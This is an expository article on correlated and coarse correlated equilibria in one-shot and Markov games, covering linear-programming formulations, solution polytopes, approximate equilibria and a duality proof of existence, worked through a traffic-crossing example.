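# Computing correlated equilibria by linear programming, and using them in repeated policy improvement for Markov games

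## What are Markov games and correlated equilibria?

In game theory, a correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over the combined actions of several players from which no player gains by deviating alone. A Markov game, or stochastic game, is played over many steps, and the players' actions at each step determine both what each of them earns now and which situation they face next. Lloyd Shapley introduced Markov games in 1953, and Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibria in 1974. Some algorithms compute a correlated equilibrium for every situation in a Markov game, work out what the players would then earn in the long run, and repeat both steps.

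### Games played once

A normal-form game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff function $u_i$ for each player $i$. All players choose their actions at the same time, and then the game ends. A joint action $a = (a_i, a_{-i})$ consists of one action for each player, where $a_i$ is player $i$'s action and $a_{-i}$ is everyone else's. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over one player's actions, and players randomise independently. A Nash equilibrium is a mixed strategy for each player such that no player can raise their expected payoff by changing only their own strategy.

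Suppose two drivers reach a crossing at the same time, and each can yield or go. The payoffs below are a standard version of the game of Chicken, with the row driver's payoff first.

| | Yield | Go |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Go** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes and the other yields, for payoffs of 7 and 2. In the third, each driver yields with probability 2/3. Yielding then earns $6 \cdot \tfrac23 + 2 \cdot \tfrac13 = 4\tfrac23$ and going earns $7 \cdot \tfrac23 = 4\tfrac23$, so neither driver has a reason to change. Both drivers go, and collide, with probability 1/9.

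### Correlated equilibrium

Now suppose a traffic light at the crossing shows green to one driver and red to the other, with each driver equally likely to get green. A driver who sees red knows that the other has green, and prefers yielding (2) to a collision (0). A driver who sees green expects the other to stop, and prefers going (7) to yielding (6). So both obey the light without enforcement. They earn 4.5 each on average and never collide. Independent mixed strategies can't produce this pattern, because two drivers who each go half the time independently will sometimes go together.

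A light shows both drivers the same information, but a mediator who speaks to each driver privately can do better. The mediator draws one of three joint actions with probability 1/3 each: both yield, only the row driver goes, or only the column driver goes. The mediator then tells each driver only their own part. A driver who hears "go" knows that the other heard "yield", so going earns 7 and yielding earns 6. A driver who hears "yield" knows only that the other is equally likely to yield or to go, so yielding earns $(6+2)/2 = 4$ on average and going earns $(7+0)/2 = 3.5$. Each driver therefore does best to obey, and each averages 5. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) points out that no averaging over the Nash equilibria of this game gives both players 5. The instructions must be private because a driver who learned that both had heard "yield"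 would go, earning 7 instead of 6.

The original formulation, in Aumann's (1974) *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, was slightly more general and let players base their choices on chance events that each observes only in part. Forges and Ray (2024), in a retrospective of the same title, retell one of his examples, set in a three-action game that contains the crossing game. Chance picks A, B or C with equal probability. The first player learns only whether the outcome was A, and the second only whether it was C. If the first player "goes" on A and the second on C, they reproduce the three-way draw above. A correlated equilibrium in this sense is a Nash equilibrium of the enlarged game, in which players observe their signals before acting.

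Any such arrangement, however elaborate its signals, leads to some distribution over joint actions, and a mediator could draw from that distribution directly and pass on the recommendations. Forges and Ray call this the canonical representation. It lets one forget about the signals and define the equilibrium by the distribution alone. A distribution $p$ over joint actions is a correlated equilibrium (CE) if, for every player $i$, every recommendation $a_i$ and every alternative $b_i$,

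$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i, a_{-i})\,\big[\,u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(b_i, a_{-i})\,\big] \;\ge\; 0 .$$

The chance mechanism or mediator draws $a$ from $p$, and player $i$ hears only $a_i$. Dividing the sum by the total probability of hearing $a_i$ gives the player's expected gain from obeying instead of switching to $b_i$, conditional on what $a_i$ reveals about the other players' recommendations. These incentive constraints are linear in $p$, so a linear program can find a correlated equilibrium.

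Players follow a mediator's recommendations only if they cannot do better by deviating. Aumann's 1987 paper illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other player gets 0. If a coin toss chose which player defects, each would get 3 on average, more than from mutual cooperation. But the player assigned to cooperate would get more by defecting, whatever the other does, so this arrangement is not a correlated equilibrium.

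The definition doesn't require a real mediator. Aumann's main theorem in 1987 showed that if players start from the same prior beliefs about everything, including one another's choices, and each maximises expected payoff given what they know, their play follows a correlated equilibrium distribution even if nobody coordinated them. The argument depends heavily on the common prior, which real players may not share. In computation, it is usually more convenient to treat the mediator as a real program that finds $p$, draws from it, and sends out the recommendations. *Noncooperative Virtual Queue Coordination via Uncertainty-Aware Correlated Equilibria* (2026) describes such a coordinator for airlines that share a virtual queue, where each airline remains free to ignore the advice.

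### The coarse version, and how the three notions nest

A weaker condition asks players to decide earlier. In a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), each player chooses between accepting whatever recommendation comes and committing to one fixed action before hearing it. The distribution $p$ qualifies if, for every player $i$ and every fixed action $b_i$,

$$\sum_{a} p(a)\,u_i(a) \;\ge\; \sum_{a} p(a)\,u_i(b_i, a_{-i}) .$$

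Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, players randomise independently, so a player learns nothing about the others' actions from their own recommendation. Each player's strategy also puts probability only on best responses to the others' strategies, so following any recommendation is optimal. Every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, because summing the CE constraints for a given $b_i$ over all recommendations $a_i$ gives the CCE constraint. If switching to $b_i$ does not raise a player's expected payoff after any recommendation, choosing $b_i$ before hearing the recommendation cannot raise it on average.

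Neither converse is true. The three-way draw at the crossing is a correlated equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium. For the other converse, Forges and Ray give a counterexample due to Moulin and Vial, a game in which the first player picks a row and the second picks a column.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Centre** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

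The only correlated equilibrium here is Top and Left, which gives each player 3. Drawing the three diagonal cells with equal probability gives each player 4, and no fixed action earns more than $2\tfrac23$ against that draw, so the draw is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a first player who is told "Bottom" knows that the second was told "Right", and can get 4 by playing Top instead of 2 by obeying. A coarse correlated equilibrium therefore relies on players following their recommendations even after learning something that makes them regret agreeing to do so. With only two actions per player, the two concepts coincide, because the sum over recommendations then contains only one constraint that is not trivially zero.

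### Markov games

The drivers at the crossing meet once, but Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, studied players who meet repeatedly in changing circumstances. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, credit him with the first general dynamic model of a game. In his model, two players had exactly opposed interests, and play had a positive chance of stopping at every step. Later authors allowed any number of players and any rewards, and mostly replaced the chance of stopping with a discount factor.

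*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) sets out that modern form in full. A Markov game has a finite set of states and, at each state, a set of actions for every player. When the players take joint action $a$ in state $s$, player $i$ receives a reward $r_i(s,a)$ and the game moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. If we read $\gamma$ as the probability that the game continues for another step, we recover Shapley's model. A state's stage game is the one-shot game whose payoffs are the immediate rewards in that state.

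A joint policy $\pi$ says with what probability the players take each joint action. It need not treat them as independent, so a mediator's recommendations fit in without any change. The value of a policy to player $i$ from state $s$ is the expected discounted sum of its rewards,

$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, r_i(s_t, a_t) \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\Big],$$

and the Q-value is what the player gets if everyone takes joint action $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards:

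$$Q_i^{\pi}(s,a) = r_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_i^{\pi}(s').$$

The second term is the discounted continuation value. (Farina and colleagues multiply the rewards by $1-\gamma$ to keep values between 0 and 1. This changes the scale and nothing else.)

Suppose the two drivers meet at the crossing every day, with $\gamma = 0.9$, until they collide. A collision moves them to a wreck state, where both earn 0 for ever. If they follow the mediator's three-way draw each day, they never collide, and the value $V$ to each satisfies $V = 5 + 0.9V$, so $V = 50$. For the row driver, the Q-values at the crossing are $6 + 45 = 51$ when both yield, 47 when only the row driver yields, 52 when only the row driver goes, and 0 for a collision. In the one-shot game, a driver who hears "yield" loses half a point in expectation by going. In the Markov game, the same driver expects 49 from yielding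 and 26 from going, because a collision also loses all future rewards.

Policies differ in what they may depend on.

- A **stationary** policy uses the same distribution over joint actions whenever the players visit a given state. The daily three-way draw is one.
- A **nonstationary Markov** policy may also depend on the time step: the row driver goes first on odd days and the column driver on even days.
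- A **history-dependent** policy may use everything that has happened so far. The drivers might take turns until one of them jumps the queue, after which that driver must always yield.

The notions of equilibrium carry over to Markov games, with long-run value in place of payoff. A policy is an equilibrium if no player can raise its own value by deviating alone. Shapley proved that his two-player games have optimal stationary strategies, and in 1964 Fink proved that stationary Nash equilibria also exist in games with many players and arbitrary rewards. Farina and colleagues note that no player can gain by deviating from such an equilibrium, even if the deviation depends on the whole history. The difficulty of finding an equilibrium differs greatly among the three classes of policy.

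### One decision maker

A Markov game with one player is a Markov decision process. Two classical methods solve it when the rewards and transition probabilities are known, and the following example illustrates both. In state A, the player can stay and earn 1, or move to state B and earn 0 for that step. In state B, the player earns 2 at every step forever. With discount factor $\gamma = 0.9$, the value of B is $2/(1-0.9) = 20$. The value of A is $0.9 \cdot 20 = 18$ if the player moves immediately and $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ if the player always stays.

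Value iteration starts from any guess $V_0$ and repeatedly takes the best action against the current guess:

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_k(s') \,\Big].$$

With initial values of zero, the first round gives A a value of 1 and B a value of 2. In the second round, staying looks better in A, at 1.9 against 1.8 for moving. In the third, moving is better, at 3.42 against 2.71, and it remains better in every later round. The method always converges, because changing the guess by at most $d$ in every state changes each bracket, and hence the maximum, by at most $\gamma d$. The largest error therefore shrinks by at least the factor $\gamma$ in every round, whatever the starting point. Convergence can be slow when $\gamma$ is near 1. In this example, it takes 44 rounds to bring the error in B below one per cent of its true value.

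Policy iteration takes more computation per round than value iteration but usually needs fewer rounds. It starts from a policy and computes that policy's exact long-run value by solving a system of linear equations, one per state. In each state, it then switches to an action that is best given those values, and repeats. If the player begins by always staying in A, the values are 10 and 20. Moving is then worth 18, compared with 10 for staying, so the policy changes. The new values are 18 and 20, staying is worth only $1 + 0.9 \cdot 18 = 17.2$, and the method stops with the optimal policy. Each switch leaves the player at least as well off from every state, and strictly better off from some state unless the policy was already optimal. A finite problem has finitely many policies that pick one action per state, so the process must end.

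Both methods take a maximum over actions, which is not well defined with several players, because the best action for one depends on what the others do at the same moment. For two players with opposed interests, Shapley replaced the maximum with the value of the stage game, which is the most that one player can guarantee and also the least that the other can hold that player to. *Solving Markov Games* (Cevher, 2022), a set of lecture slides, gives the resulting form of value iteration, whose error shrinks at the same rate $\gamma$ per round. But the crossing game has no single value. Its Nash equilibria are worth 7, 2 or $4\tfrac23$ to the row driver, and its correlated equilibria give a whole range of values in between. Games in which several players have partly shared interests therefore need some other replacement for the maximum.

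## How is a correlated equilibrium found by linear programming?

A correlated equilibrium of the game at each state can replace that maximum, and a linear program can find one. A linear program maximises or minimises a linear function of unknowns, subject to linear equations and inequalities. For now the game is one-shot, and a table lists every player's payoff at every joint action.

### Deriving the constraints

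The unknowns are the probabilities $p(a)$, one for each joint action $a$. They must be at least 0 and sum to 1, which are both linear constraints. The remaining requirement is that no player expects to gain by deviating from their recommended action.

Suppose player $i$ hears the recommendation $a_i$. The mediator gives this recommendation with total probability $P(a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i, a_{-i})$, so the player now assigns probability $p(a_i, a_{-i})/P(a_i)$ to the others having heard $a_{-i}$. Obeying is at least as good as switching to $b_i$ if

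$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \frac{p(a_i, a_{-i})}{P(a_i)}\,\big[\,u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(b_i, a_{-i})\,\big] \;\ge\; 0 .$$

This inequality is not linear, because each term divides one unknown by a sum of unknowns. But every term has the same positive denominator, $P(a_i)$, so multiplying both sides by it leaves the incentive constraint from the definition of a correlated equilibrium. That constraint is linear, because its brackets contain only numbers from the payoff table and its left side is therefore a weighted sum of the unknowns. Kandasamy's course slides, *Solving Games via Linear Programs*, show the same cancellation for a game with two actions per player. If the mediator never recommends an action, the probabilities conditional on that recommendation are undefined, but the multiplied inequality is $0 \ge 0$, which always holds. We therefore don't need to know in advance which actions the equilibrium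 will use.

A player might also plan several switches at once, such as "play $b$ when I hear $a$, and $d$ when I hear $c$". Such a plan is a switching rule, a function $f$ from recommendations to actions. A player with $A$ actions has $A^A$ switching rules. *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues, 2023) lists the switching-rule condition, the conditional inequality and the incentive constraint as equivalent definitions. The gain from a rule is the sum of the gains from its switches, so if no single switch is profitable, no rule is either. The program therefore needs only $A(A-1)$ constraints for each player, one per single switch.

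### The full program and its size

With the players' total payoff as the objective, the program is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise} \quad & \sum_a p(a) \sum_i u_i(a) \\
\text{subject to} \quad & \sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i, a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(b_i, a_{-i})\big] \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } i,\ a_i,\ b_i \ne a_i, \\
& \sum_a p(a) = 1, \qquad p(a) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } a .
\end{aligned}
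$$

Any other linear objective could replace the total, and the choice matters a lot when the program runs at every state of a Markov game.

With $n$ players and $A$ actions each, the program for a correlated equilibrium has $A^n$ unknowns and $nA(A-1)$ incentive constraints. The program for a coarse correlated equilibrium has the same unknowns and objective, but only $nA$ incentive constraints, one for each player $i$ and fixed action $b_i$.

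| Players | Actions each | Unknowns | CE constraints | CCE constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 180 | 20 |
| 5 | 4 | 1,024 | 60 | 20 |
| 10 | 4 | 1,048,576 | 120 | 40 |

As the number of players increases, the number of constraints grows slowly, but the number of unknowns grows exponentially. The payoff table, with $nA^n$ entries, grows just as fast. Linear programming can therefore find an equilibrium, and even the best equilibrium for a linear objective, in time polynomial in the size of the table (Farina, 2024, *Setting and equilibria*). Kandasamy gives a worst-case running time for interior-point methods proportional to $v^2 c^{3/2}$, where $v$ is the number of unknowns and $c$ the number of constraints. That is little computation for two players with ten actions each, but far too much for twenty players. Games that large need methods that avoid writing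 out the table.

The incentive constraints contain only differences between a player's own payoffs. *Combinatorics of Correlated Equilibria* (Brandenburg, Hollering and Portakal, 2022) proves that multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves the set of equilibria unchanged. But expressing one player's payoffs in pence instead of pounds makes them count a hundred times as much in the objective's total, so the program may select a different equilibrium from the same set.

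### The crossing game, solved

In the crossing game from the previous section, both drivers get 6 if they both yield and 0 if they both go. If only one goes, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. Write $p_{YG}$ for the probability that the row driver yields and the column driver goes, and define $p_{YY}$, $p_{GY}$ and $p_{GG}$ in the same way. The four incentive constraints are as follows.

- The row driver hears "yield": $\;p_{YY}(6-7) + p_{YG}(2-0) \ge 0$, so $p_{YY} \le 2p_{YG}$.
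- The row driver hears "go": $\;p_{GY}(7-6) + p_{GG}(0-2) \ge 0$, so $p_{GY} \ge 2p_{GG}$.
- The column driver hears "yield": $\;p_{YY}(6-7) + p_{GY}(2-0) \ge 0$, so $p_{YY} \le 2p_{GY}$.
- The column driver hears "go": $\;p_{YG}(7-6) + p_{GG}(0-2) \ge 0$, so $p_{YG} \ge 2p_{GG}$.

Because each driver has only two actions, the same inequalities also describe the coarse correlated equilibria. Hart and Nisan (2013) note this equivalence in *The Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibria*.

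The objective is $12p_{YY} + 9p_{YG} + 9p_{GY}$. Since the probabilities sum to 1, we can rewrite it as $9(1 - p_{GG}) + 3p_{YY}$. The drivers should therefore never collide, and they should both yield as often as the constraints allow. Averaging the two "yield" constraints gives $p_{YY} \le p_{YG} + p_{GY}$, and the right side is at most $1 - p_{YY}$. Hence $p_{YY}$ is at most 1/2 and the total is at most $9 + 1.5 = 10.5$. Only one distribution reaches this bound: both yield with probability 1/2, each driver goes alone with probability 1/4, and they never both go. Each driver then gets 5.25 on average. (Adding up constraints with suitable weights to bound the objective is the idea behind the dual program, which the next section takes up.)

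The three-way draw with equal probabilities gave each driver only 5. A driver who heard "yield" in that draw strictly preferred to obey, so the mediator could recommend mutual yielding somewhat more often. The optimum does so until a driver who hears "yield" is indifferent, believing that the other yields with probability 2/3 and expecting $4\tfrac23$ from either action. With different payoffs, the mediator may be unable to improve on the three-way draw. In von Stengel's lecture slides, *Correlated Equilibria*, mutual yielding pays 4 each, going alone pays 5 against 1, and a collision pays 0. Disobeying "yield" gains 1 if the other driver yields and loses 1 if the other goes, so a driver told to yield will obey only if the other goes at least half the time. The three-way draw is then already the best equilibrium, with an average of $3\tfrac13$ each.

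Minimising the total payoff in the original game gives $p_{YG} = p_{GY} = 2/5$ and $p_{GG} = 1/5$, so the drivers never both yield. Each driver gets 3.6 on average, less than the $4\tfrac23$ each gets in the mixed Nash equilibrium, but neither can gain by disobeying alone. A driver who hears "yield" knows that the other is about to go, so yielding is better. A driver who hears "go" faces a one-in-three chance of a collision, which makes going and yielding equally good. A correlated equilibrium can therefore coordinate players on something worse than independent play, and a program with no objective may return such a solution.

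### The shape of the solution set

Each linear inequality has a flat boundary in the space of distributions, so the correlated equilibria form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners. Because the polytope is convex, any weighted average of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium. At the crossing, for example, the drivers could toss a coin in public to choose between two mediators, each of whom gives advice worth following.

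The equilibria of the crossing game form a polytope with five corners.

| Corner | $p_{YY}$ | $p_{YG}$ | $p_{GY}$ | $p_{GG}$ | Row, column payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 5.25, 5.25 |
| Mixed Nash | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 | $4\tfrac23$, $4\tfrac23$ |
| Row driver always goes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7, 2 |
| Column driver always goes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2, 7 |
| Lowest total | 0 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 3.6, 3.6 |

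The polytope consists of two pyramids that share a triangular base. The three Nash equilibria are the corners of the base, and the best and worst equilibria are the two tips. MacDermed, Narayan and colleagues, in *Quick Polytope Approximation of all Correlated Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, plot the payoffs of all the equilibria in the polytope. These payoffs fill a four-sided region with corners at (7, 2), (2, 7), (5.25, 5.25) and (3.6, 3.6). The mixed Nash equilibrium is a corner of the polytope, but its payoffs lie inside this region because some equilibria give both drivers more and others give both less.

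The Nash equilibria on their own do not form a convex set. Averaging the two equilibria in which one driver always goes gives the traffic light, which independent drivers cannot reproduce. For two players with two actions each, independence requires $p_{YY}\,p_{GG} = p_{YG}\,p_{GY}$, a quadratic equation that defines a curved surface. At the crossing, this surface touches the polytope at only three points, the Nash equilibria. Let $m$ be the smaller of $p_{YG}$ and $p_{GY}$. The incentive constraints give $p_{YY} \le 2m$ and $p_{GG} \le m/2$, so $p_{YY}\,p_{GG} \le m^2 \le p_{YG}\,p_{GY}$. Independence requires both inequalities to be equalities, which happens only at the three Nash equilibria.

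With more players or actions, the Nash equilibria can be much more complicated. Farina's notes include a three-player game from Nau, Canovas and Hansen in which every payoff is a whole number between 0 and 3, but the only Nash equilibrium has irrational probabilities involving $\sqrt{601}$. When the payoffs are rational, the corners of the correlated equilibrium polytope are too, because each corner solves a system of linear equations with rational coefficients. A computer can therefore store a correlated equilibrium exactly even when it can only approximate the Nash equilibrium.

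Sometimes the polytope is a single point. Kandasamy's example is the following game.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 8 | 3, 4 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 5 | 2, 6 |

Numbering the rows and columns 1 and 2, the four incentive constraints are $6p_{11} \le p_{12}$, $p_{22} \le 6p_{21}$, $p_{21} \le 4p_{11}$ and $4p_{12} \le p_{22}$. Put together, they form a loop:

$$4p_{12} \;\le\; p_{22} \;\le\; 6p_{21} \;\le\; 24p_{11} \;\le\; 4p_{12} .$$

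The loop begins and ends with the same quantity, so all the inequalities must be equalities. The only solution is $p = (1, 6, 4, 24)/35$, in the order $p_{11}, p_{12}, p_{21}, p_{22}$, which is the game's mixed Nash equilibrium. The first player plays Top with probability 1/5 and the second plays Left with probability 1/7. A mediator can't improve on independent play here, whatever the objective. Calvó-Armengol, in *The Set of Correlated Equilibria 2 x 2 Games*, calls games like this competitive. The other two-by-two games without dominant strategies are coordination or anticoordination games, whose polytopes have five corners, as at the crossing.

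When the constraints do not make it obvious whether the equilibrium is unique, *A Game of Competition for Risk* (2023) describes a test that can settle it. The test is to maximise and then minimise each unknown over the polytope. If the maximum and minimum are equal for every unknown, there is only one equilibrium.

Larger games have far more complicated polytopes. In *On the Dimensions of Correlated Equilibrium Polytopes of Generic Games*, Draisma, Hoyer and Portakal (2026) compute the polytope of a game with two players and three actions each, and find that it has 79 corners. They also prove that the polytope of a generic game (one without exact coincidences among the payoffs) either has the maximum possible dimension or is a copy of the polytope of a smaller game, formed by removing some actions. Listing all the corners soon becomes impractical as games grow, but a linear program can find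 the best corner without listing them.

### Allowing small violations

Numerical solvers and learning algorithms usually find distributions that satisfy the constraints only approximately. In an approximate correlated equilibrium, each player can gain up to a small amount $\varepsilon$ by disobeying. There are two main ways to measure this gain.

The first averages over recommendations. It requires that

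$$\sum_{a} p(a)\,\big[\,u_i(f(a_i), a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\,\big] \;\le\; \varepsilon \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every switching rule } f .$$

The second applies separately to each recommendation that a player might hear:

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \frac{p(a_i, a_{-i})}{P(a_i)}\,\big[\,u_i(b_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i, a_{-i})\,\big] \;\le\; \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } i,\ b_i \text{ and all } a_i \text{ with } P(a_i) > 0 .$$

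The gain in the first condition is an average of the gains in the second, weighted by how often the player hears each recommendation, so if every conditional gain is at most $\varepsilon$, the average is too. The converse fails because a large gain after a rare recommendation hardly affects the average. Suppose the mediator at the crossing tells the column driver to go every day, and tells the row driver to yield on 99 days out of 100 and to go on the other. A row driver who hears "go" will certainly collide if he obeys, and would gain 2 by yielding. Averaged over all days, the gain is only 0.02. This distribution is therefore a 0.02-approximate equilibrium by the first measure, but no better than 2-approximate by the second.

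*Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) uses both definitions. Its algorithms produce equilibria in the stricter, conditional sense, and its hardness results apply even to the looser, averaged one, so each theorem uses the definition that makes it stronger. The averaged definition is common elsewhere, for example in *Settling the Support Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* (2026).

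Both versions can be written as linear programs when $\varepsilon$ is fixed. For the conditional version, multiplying by $P(a_i)$ as before leaves $\varepsilon P(a_i)$ on the right side, which is linear in the unknowns. The averaged version would need $A^A$ constraints per player if we wrote out every switching rule. It is easier to add one unknown for each player and recommendation. Each new unknown must be at least 0 and at least as large as the unnormalised gain from every switch after that recommendation, and each player's new unknowns must sum to at most $\varepsilon$.

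A third measure allows each multiplied constraint to fail by $\varepsilon$. Babichenko, Barman and Peretz (2013), in *Small-Support Approximate Correlated Equilibria*, argue that it means very little in games with many actions. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the mediator picks a number $j$ from 1 to 1,000 at random and tells every player to take action $j$. Each recommendation has probability 0.001, so no single constraint can fail by more than 0.001, whatever the game. Yet in a game that pays 0 when the players match and 1 when they differ, each player would gain 1 by switching every time. No larger average gain is possible at this $\varepsilon$, since a lemma in *Computational Rationalization* (2013) shows that a violation of $\varepsilon$ in each constraint adds up to at most $A\varepsilon$ in the averaged sense, which is 1 here.

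The third measure still matters in practice, because floating-point solvers normally allow a small violation of each constraint. With ten actions and a tolerance of one millionth, the averaged gain is at most one hundred-thousandth. The conditional gain has no comparable bound. A player who hears a recommendation with a probability of one in a million might gain a whole unit by disobeying it.

### What a solver returns

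A linear objective over a polytope always has an optimum at a corner, though other points may be optimal too. The simplex method for solving linear programs moves from corner to neighbouring corner and stops when no neighbour is better, so it always returns a corner.

Corners have the practical advantage of using few joint actions. At a corner, at least as many constraints hold with equality as there are unknowns. Only $nA(A-1) + 1$ of the constraints are not of the form $p(a) \ge 0$, so at most that many probabilities can be nonzero. *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games* (2010) credits this bound to Germano and Lugosi. With five players and four actions each, a corner uses at most 61 of the 1,024 joint actions. But Babichenko and colleagues prove that finding the exact equilibrium that uses the fewest joint actions is NP-hard, even for two players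 with opposed interests.

Approximate equilibria can use even fewer joint actions. Babichenko and colleagues show that for a fixed $\varepsilon$, the number needed grows only polylogarithmically with the numbers of players and actions. For two players with $N$ actions each, *Settling the Support Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* proves matching lower bounds over a range of $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, a coarse correlated equilibrium needs on the order of $\log N/\varepsilon^2$ joint actions, and a correlated equilibrium needs on the order of $\log^2 N/\varepsilon^4$.

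The solution is less predictable when several equilibria tie. Brandenburg and colleagues use a harsher version of the crossing, in which a driver who goes alone gets 1, a driver who stops gets 0, and each driver in a collision gets −99. Both equilibria in which the same driver always goes reach the highest possible total, 1, as does every mixture of the two, including the fair traffic light. The fair light lies in the middle of an edge of the polytope, so the simplex method cannot return it. It returns one of the edge's two ends, depending on details such as the order in which the program lists the joint actions. An interior-point method approaches the optimum from inside the polytope and typically ends somewhere in the middle of the edge, unless the software then moves the solution to a corner, as many packages do by default.

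A second program can break the tie by keeping the total at 1 and maximising the smaller of the two payoffs, which selects the fair light at 0.5 each. But the tie exists only when the two drivers' payoffs for going alone are exactly equal. If the row driver's rises from 1 to 1.001, the only equilibrium with the highest total is the one where the row driver always goes, so the second program has only one feasible solution. If the column driver's payoff rises instead, the column driver always goes. A payoff change of 0.001 can therefore shift a driver's expected payoff from 0 to 1, even though it barely changes the polytope.

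## Why does the program always have a solution, and how can it be solved with many players?

At the crossing, adding up incentive constraints with suitable weights showed that no equilibrium gives the drivers a total above 10.5. The weights were 3/4 on each of the two "yield" constraints, $2p_{YG} - p_{YY} \ge 0$ and $2p_{GY} - p_{YY} \ge 0$. In any equilibrium their weighted sum is at least 0, so adding it to the total payoff cannot lower it:

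$$12p_{YY} + 9p_{YG} + 9p_{GY} \;\le\; 10.5\,p_{YY} + 10.5\,p_{YG} + 10.5\,p_{GY} \;\le\; 10.5 .$$

Finding the weights that give the lowest bound is itself a linear program, called the dual. It has one weight for each incentive constraint and one constraint for each joint action. A version of the dual proves that every game has a correlated equilibrium and leads to an algorithm for games with too many joint actions to list.

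### Existence by duality

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, which is also a correlated equilibrium, so a correlated equilibrium always exists. Aumann gave this argument, as *Correlated Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar, 2008) recounts. But Nash's theorem rests on a fixed-point theorem, a more advanced tool than should be needed to show that some linear inequalities have a solution. *Existence of Correlated Equilibria* (Hart and Schmeidler, 1989) gives a direct proof by duality. The version below follows *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games* (Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2008), which makes each step explicit enough to compute.

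Suppose that a game had no correlated equilibrium. Linear programming duality then guarantees non-negative weights $y_i(a_i, b_i)$, one for each incentive constraint, such that

$$\sum_i \sum_{b_i} y_i(a_i,b_i)\,\big[\,u_i(a) - u_i(b_i,a_{-i})\,\big] \;\le\; -1 \quad \text{for every joint action } a .$$

Each bracket is what player $i$ gains by obeying instead of switching to $b_i$, so we call the left side the weighted gain at $a$. If such weights exist, the game has no equilibrium. Averaging the weighted gain over an equilibrium would give a weighted sum of the incentive constraints, which is at least 0, but the weighted gain is at most −1 at every $a$, so its average is also at most −1. Conversely, by duality, a game without an equilibrium must have such weights. To prove that every game has an equilibrium, it is therefore enough to show that no game has such weights.

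Take any weights, and read $y_i(a_i,b_i)$ as the rate at which player $i$ switches from $a_i$ to $b_i$. These rates define a Markov chain on the player's own actions. Every finite Markov chain has a stationary distribution $x_i$, under which the flow out of each action $c$ equals the flow into it:

$$x_i(c)\sum_{b} y_i(c,b) \;=\; \sum_{b} x_i(b)\,y_i(b,c) .$$

Solving these linear equations gives $x_i$. (If all of a player's rates are zero, any distribution works.) Suppose every player draws an action independently from their own stationary distribution. For fixed actions $a_{-i}$ of the other players, the payoff $u_i(c,a_{-i})$ enters the average weighted gain with a plus sign when player $i$ is at $c$ and might leave, and with a minus sign when the player is elsewhere and might switch to $c$. Its total coefficient is therefore the flow out of $c$ minus the flow into $c$, which is 0. Every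 payoff cancels, so the average weighted gain is 0. But if the weighted gain were at most −1 at every joint action, its average would also be at most −1. So no such weights exist, and every game has a correlated equilibrium.

At the crossing, suppose the row driver switches from "yield" to "go" at rate 1 and back at rate 2. The flows balance when the driver yields with probability 2/3 and goes with probability 1/3. If the column driver yields, the row driver's average weighted gain is $\tfrac23 \cdot 1 \cdot (6-7) + \tfrac13 \cdot 2 \cdot (7-6) = 0$. If the column driver goes, it is $\tfrac23 \cdot 1 \cdot (2-0) + \tfrac13 \cdot 2 \cdot (0-2) = 0$. Suppose the column driver switches at rate 1 in both directions, and so yields or goes with probability 1/2 each. The weighted gains are then as follows.

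| | Both yield | Only column goes | Only row goes | Both go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row driver's weighted gain | −1 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Column driver's weighted gain | −1 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| **Total** | −2 | 3 | 4 | −6 |
| Probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The totals average to 0, so these rates cannot solve the dual. Two of the four totals are positive. The row driver's probabilities match the mixed Nash equilibrium only because of the rates in this example. The independent draw in the last row is not an equilibrium, since a row driver who hears "go" would rather yield. This draw rules out only one set of weights, and ruling out others requires different draws. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden point out that the draw depends only on the weights, so the same weights give the same draw in every game with the same numbers of actions.

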